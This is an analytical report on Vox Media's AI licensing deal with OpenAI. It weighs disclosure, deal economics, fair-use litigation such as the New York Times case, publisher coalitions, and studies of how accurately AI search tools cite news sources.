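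A better test would compare The Verge's OpenAI coverage before and after May 2024 with coverage at similar sites whose owners had no deal. Raters who didn't know which site a story came from could judge its tone. They could also rate coverage of Google, to check whether The Verge's tone had changed toward AI companies in general. The comparison would still be imperfect, because publishers choose whether to sign with OpenAI or sue it, and those that sign may have been friendlier to begin with. It is unclear whether anyone has done such a study of OpenAI's licensing deals.

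There is better evidence on advertising. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared the mutual funds that five American publications recommended with the advertising that fund companies bought in them. Three personal finance magazines favored their advertisers' funds, even after the economists accounted for differences between the funds, but two national newspapers did not. Payments can therefore affect coverage at some publications and not others, perhaps depending on how much they need the money. Outsiders can't judge how much Vox Media needed OpenAI's money.

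### Whether a disclosure helps readers

Telling readers about a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily protect them from it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with a jar of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the coins' value with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participants guessed high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the participants didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

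A Verge reporter doesn't earn a bonus for praising OpenAI, so the advisers' behavior may not carry over to newsrooms. The participants' difficulty probably does carry over, because readers who learn that Vox Media has an agreement with OpenAI still have to decide how much to discount the story, and The Verge's notices contain little information to help them decide.

Smith suggested to Patel that disclosure can also make people too suspicious. He argued that after members of Congress had to report their stock trades, social media accounts picked out the winners and convinced the public that corruption was widespread, which research had not shown. Smith has an interest in the question, since the heads of companies that Semafor covers sit on the advisory board of one of its conferences. He may still be right that disclosure can reduce trust, but that would not be a reason for The Verge to leave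 the notice out, because some readers may have trusted its OpenAI coverage more because they didn't know about the deal.

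## Whether publishers gain from such deals

Vox Media never disclosed what OpenAI paid, so outsiders can't calculate whether the company gained from the deal. They can still check some of the arguments for and against such deals, partly because other publishers have said more about theirs and have signed further contracts since 2024.

### Selling now or waiting

In The Verge's interview *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), Nick Thompson of The Atlantic defended the decision to Patel. He said OpenAI could use The Atlantic's articles in any model it built over the next two years, but not in later ones unless the two sides signed again. Vox Media hasn't revealed whether its own deal has such a term. Patel, who hadn't seen Vox Media's contract, suspected that all these deals were similar. If Vox Media got the same term, OpenAI can keep the models it has already trained on Verge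 articles but has to leave those articles out of new ones.

Thompson counted the money as real income for 2024 and 2025 and warned against expecting it in 2026. He signed partly because waiting was risky. He said every news publisher would get much more from AI companies if The New York Times won its copyright suit against OpenAI, and much less if it lost. Patel, a former copyright lawyer, called the case a coin flip. Some AI developers had also told Thompson that they might soon train on text written by models and not need journalism at all.

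Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI offers a publisher $4 million a year now, and would offer $8 million if the Times won its lawsuit but only $1 million if it lost. At even odds, the later offer would average $4.5 million, slightly more than the present one, but the publisher would earn nothing until the court ruled. With a two-year contract, it would collect $4 million a year in the meantime and could still ask for $8 million if the Times won. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly if a low first price would reduce later offers.

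Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, thought publishers were selling too early and too cheaply. Her essay *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024) appeared in The Atlantic days before the magazine announced its own deal. She wrote that OpenAI had been offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year, and called the deals "settling without litigation". She urged publishers to be patient and protect their archives. She also doubted that they could ever negotiate a fair share of AI revenue, because nobody outside the AI companies can check how much of the training data comes from publishers. The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *Selling Your House For Firewood*, called the sums "peanuts for OpenAI".

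News Corp's experience suggests that selling content early doesn't ruin the price later buyers will pay. By press estimates, its OpenAI deal is worth about $50 million a year. In March 2026 it signed a three-year contract with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). News Corp could sell much the same material twice at a similar rate. But the price hadn't clearly risen in two years, and News Corp is in a stronger position than most publishers.

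People Inc. is a closer comparison for Vox Media, since it publishes consumer magazines and websites. It signed with OpenAI in 2024 under its old name, Dotdash Meredith. Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers' AI licensing deals* reported that the company's owner, IAC, said at the time that the contract was not exclusive and that it hoped for others. People Inc. has since signed with Meta for what one of its executives called an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". For the third quarter of 2026 it reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but the AI companies' share is not public.

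Publishers that waited may have missed the chance to sell OpenAI the right to train on their work. Digiday found that OpenAI's 2025 announcements with The Guardian and The Washington Post mention displaying the publishers' content but not training on it, unlike earlier agreements with Axel Springer and Time. This is only weak evidence of a change, because announcements can leave out the word "training", as Vox Media's did.

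### How a licensing market affects fair use

Thompson also argued that signing deals helps the publishers that sue. He told The Verge that The Atlantic was "setting a market" by making deals, and that this made the Times more likely to win. His argument concerns the fourth factor in fair use cases, the effect of the copying on the market for the original work.

Copying can harm the market for a work by replacing sales or by depriving the owner of license fees. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York counted lost license fees against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Publishers had set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licenses, so the court could see that a market existed and that Texaco had avoided paying. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where that decision binds the trial judge. Its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026)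 lists licensing among the kinds of revenue the newspaper says the two companies have cost it. OpenAI's contracts with Vox Media and others make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody pays for articles used in training.

This reasoning can become circular. Anyone who copies a work could have paid for it, so the lost fee counts as harm only if the owner had a right to charge. The court in the Texaco case tried to avoid the problem by considering only markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

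Judges have since disagreed about whether lost fees for AI training count as market harm in copyright cases. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware counted harm to the potential market for AI training data against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a search tool. Ross appealed. Four months later two judges in San Francisco refused to count lost training fees in authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta. None of these rulings binds the New York court.

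Vox Media's contract is also poor evidence of what training use is worth, because the payment covers archives, current articles and display together. The Atlantic's contract may be even weaker evidence about display. Anna Bross, a spokesperson for the magazine, said that OpenAI's display of its articles "cannot exceed their fair-use rights". If so, OpenAI may be paying for reliable access and a relationship free of disputes, rather than permission to copy more than the law already allows. Thompson said the Times's case would depend on many more important things.

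### Whether OpenAI is buying goodwill

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and media critic, thinks AI companies are paying for publishers' silence about "litigation and legislation". In The Decoder's *AI companies' media deals are "pure lobbying," argues journalism professor Jeff Jarvis*, he disagrees with Lessin about what publishers are owed. He believes training is fair use because journalists have always learned from one another's work, but he accepts that quoting articles in a chatbot's answers may be different. His main worry is that large publishers get deals and small ones get nothing. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute similarly called secretive deals with the biggest outlets "not a replacement for public policy" (Taipei Times, 2024).

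OpenAI's deals don't seem to have kept publishers quiet about AI in general, since Vox Media and The Atlantic both sued another AI company within nine months of signing. But Thompson said The Atlantic had considered suing OpenAI and decided against it, so the contracts may well have protected OpenAI from lawsuits by its own partners.

### Comparisons with search and social media

On the day of the announcements, Damon Beres, who edited technology coverage at The Atlantic, compared his employer's deal with publishers' earlier reliance on Facebook. In *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI*, he recalled that Facebook paid BuzzFeed to use its live video service in 2016, when BuzzFeed was valued at $1.7 billion. Facebook later ended such partnerships, and by May 2024 BuzzFeed was worth roughly $100 million. Bryan Walsh made a similar comparison at Vox. In a passage quoted in GZERO Media's *Publishers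 are cashing in on AI*, he listed search engine optimization, video and social media traffic as the industry's earlier hopes and added, "maybe this time Lucy won't pull the football away".

The end of Facebook's payments was only one of several causes of BuzzFeed's decline. Thompson replied that publishers went wrong by building their businesses and their journalism around Facebook. He told Beres that The Atlantic would publish the same stories with or without OpenAI. The distinction is a good one, because a publisher that loses a license fee can carry on, while one that hired a video team for Facebook has to lay people off when the payments end.

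By that standard, Axios has taken a bigger risk than Vox Media. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) describes a three-year deal in which OpenAI pays to start 13 local newsletters and provides free credits for its tools. In return, OpenAI can train on Axios's free articles. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, wants to find out whether AI can automate everything in a local newsroom except the journalist and the journalism. Robert Sanchez, an experienced reporter in Colorado, saw one of the new jobs as a life raft. Critics objected that the deal lets OpenAI choose which local news outlets succeed. The newsletters will need other funding when the contract ends, unless OpenAI renews it.

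Vox Media doesn't appear to have had to hire new staff or change what The Verge covered to earn its license fee from OpenAI. Whatever its size, the fee didn't prevent the later layoffs or the company's sale in two parts.

### Why publishers bargain separately

Publishers might get better terms if they negotiated as a group, since an AI company can do without one magazine more easily than without most of the press. Thompson told Patel that antitrust law prevents this, because he and Jim Bankoff, then the head of Vox Media, ran competing companies and couldn't legally agree on what to charge OpenAI.

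Thompson gave a second reason that would hold even if Congress changed the law. A consortium would presumably divide the money by the number of words each member contributed. Publishers like the Times think their words are worth more than average, so they have an incentive to stay out, which would weaken the group.

The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, The Telegraph and Sky News founded a newer coalition, Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members, including The Atlantic and The New York Times, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. SPUR's first standard gives AI companies a way to record each time they retrieve, cite or display an article or use it in an answer, and to send those records to the publisher. SPUR doesn't address price or sell licenses for its members.

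This partly answers Lessin's complaint that publishers can't check what AI companies owe them. With such records, a publisher could charge by use, as the British newspaper group Reach does in its deal with Amazon. But the standard would help much less with training, and AI companies would have to adopt it.

### Tests of credit and links

The Vox Media deal promised credit and links in ChatGPT. In an early test in June 2024, Nieman Lab asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations by publishers that had signed with OpenAI. ChatGPT made up web addresses for at least ten publications, including The Verge and Vox. It usually named the right outlet but gave an address that followed the site's usual format with some of the words or numbers wrong. The model was apparently predicting a likely address instead of looking up the real one.

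Nieman Lab's reporter said this was not a full audit and gave no error rate. Vox Media had signed only weeks earlier, and OpenAI said it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised. But the newness of the deal didn't seem to explain the errors, because ChatGPT also invented links for the Associated Press, which had signed almost a year before.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search that autumn, and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested it. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave ChatGPT a quotation from each article, and asked it for the source. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that 153 of the 200 answers were partly or entirely wrong. ChatGPT indicated only seven times that it couldn't answer accurately.

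ChatGPT got 153 of the test's 200 quotations wrong. Forty of the 200 came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, the program that fetches web pages. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 of those wrong, it also got at least 113 of the other 160 wrong, or about 71 percent. It often cited The Atlantic and the New York Post incorrectly, although both had deals with OpenAI. OpenAI called the test atypical. That is a fair objection to using the test's error rate for ordinary questions, because few people paste in a quotation and ask who published it, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT's answers so rarely expressed uncertainty.

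In March 2025, the center repeated the exercise with eight AI search tools, as described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It ran 1,600 queries in total, according to Search Engine Land. More than 60 percent of the answers were wrong, and Perplexity, the best known exception, got 37 percent wrong, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025).

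OpenAI has since replaced the models that Nieman Lab and the Tow Center tested, and current ones may do much better. In January 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* described a Wired test in which some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That test checked whether chatbots' answers reflected breaking news, not whether they credited publishers, and it is almost a year old. It is unclear how accurately ChatGPT now cites The Verge.

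### Whether ChatGPT sends readers

A publisher gains little from a correct link if nobody follows it. Thompson said that OpenAI did not guarantee The Atlantic any traffic, and he did not expect all AI search tools together to match Google within three years. No public figure exists for the visits ChatGPT sends to The Verge or to Vox Media's other former sites.

ChatGPT would have to make up a large loss of traffic from Google. Stanciuc reported that Google search sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Patel guessed in 2024 that a typical publisher got about 30 percent of its traffic from Google. A publisher with that share would lose about 10 percent of its visits.

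The damage chatbots do to a publisher depends on how it earns money. The Atlantic's staff examined the 100 most common Google searches that led people to its site, along with a sample of rarer ones, and judged which would disappear if people had a perfect chatbot. They expected to lose much more traffic than subscriptions, because people who search for The Atlantic by name are the most likely to subscribe. Vox Media relied more on advertising and shopping commissions, which shrink when traffic falls.

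Publishers lost readers from Google whether or not they signed with OpenAI, so the deals didn't cause that loss. A publisher can also appear in ChatGPT search without a deal by allowing OpenAI's crawler on its site. A deal brings extra readers only if OpenAI favors its partners or presents their links better.

A little evidence suggests that partners got more links. Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT search for news about Florida cities and found that most links about local politics and elections went to companies with OpenAI deals, while large local papers rarely appeared. OpenAI had told The Verge that partners would not automatically get priority. Some of the missing papers may have blocked OpenAI's crawler, and the owner of the Orlando Sentinel was suing the company.

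### Licensing and suing together

Publishers can license their work to one AI company and sue another. In February 2025 Vox Media joined The Atlantic, Condé Nast and other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They accused it of copying their articles to train its models, producing answers that replaced the originals, and attributing invented articles to them. Vox Media had licensed the same rights to OpenAI nine months earlier, and that license was some evidence that the rights had a market price.

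Others have done the same with different companies.

| Publisher | Has licensed work to | Has sued |
|---|---|---|
| Vox Media, before its break-up | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Meta | Cohere |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| USA Today Co. | Meta | OpenAI |
| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |

Condé Nast's contract with Meta became public on 30 November 2026. Davies learned of it from two people familiar with an internal meeting where Roger Lynch, then chief executive, had told staff. The price is unknown. David Buttle, a consultant and co-founder of SPUR, suggested that product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. If he is right, The Verge's reviews and The Strategist's recommendations may be worth more to AI companies than their number would suggest.

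A lawsuit can also end in a license. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. Lessin called the Times's decision to sue brave but feared that its case would end the same way. Such a settlement could still be a success for the publisher if the threat of a trial raised the price of the license.

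Penske Media was less successful in its competition suit against Google, which argued that Google made publishers supply material for AI summaries in return for a place in search results. The judge found no formal bargain of that kind. Thompson had identified the underlying problem in 2024, when he said that publishers can't really block Google. They lose much less by blocking OpenAI, so they have more room to negotiate with it.

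### The New York Times case

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether training on its articles was fair use. In March 2025 a judge let the case go forward. One issue is whether a chatbot's answers substitute for reading the newspaper (OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, 2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the Times and other plaintiffs 88 million records that bear on this issue. They contain ChatGPT's output from before the company added a filter against reproducing articles and books (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

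The US Justice Department took OpenAI's side on 1 September 2026. Gil (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Teams Up With OpenAI in Its Fight* that the department called training "extraordinarily" transformative, meaning that it uses the articles for a very different purpose, which favors fair use. The department also told the court to judge training separately from anything a model later produces. The filing doesn't bind the judge. The Times replied that AI companies could keep building their models if they paid fairly for what they use.

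On 29 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed a compromise under which training on freely available material would be fair use but copying expressive passages into answers would not (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). Wikimedia has an interest in both halves, because it uses AI tools to help its editors and wants people to keep visiting and editing Wikipedia. Companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already pay it for access to Wikipedia's content, although anyone may read and copy Wikipedia for free. They may be paying for a convenient and reliable supply, which publishers could sell even if the Times lost.

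If the court adopted Wikimedia's distinction, AI companies would have little reason to pay for training on articles that anyone can read online. They would still need permission to reproduce substantial passages in answers, and a publisher that publishes new reporting every day would have something to sell. The Verge's current articles would then be worth more to Penske in a negotiation than the archive that Vox Media licensed in 2024. If the Times won on training, the archive would become valuable again, and Penske could ask OpenAI to pay for it once any license Vox Media had granted expired.
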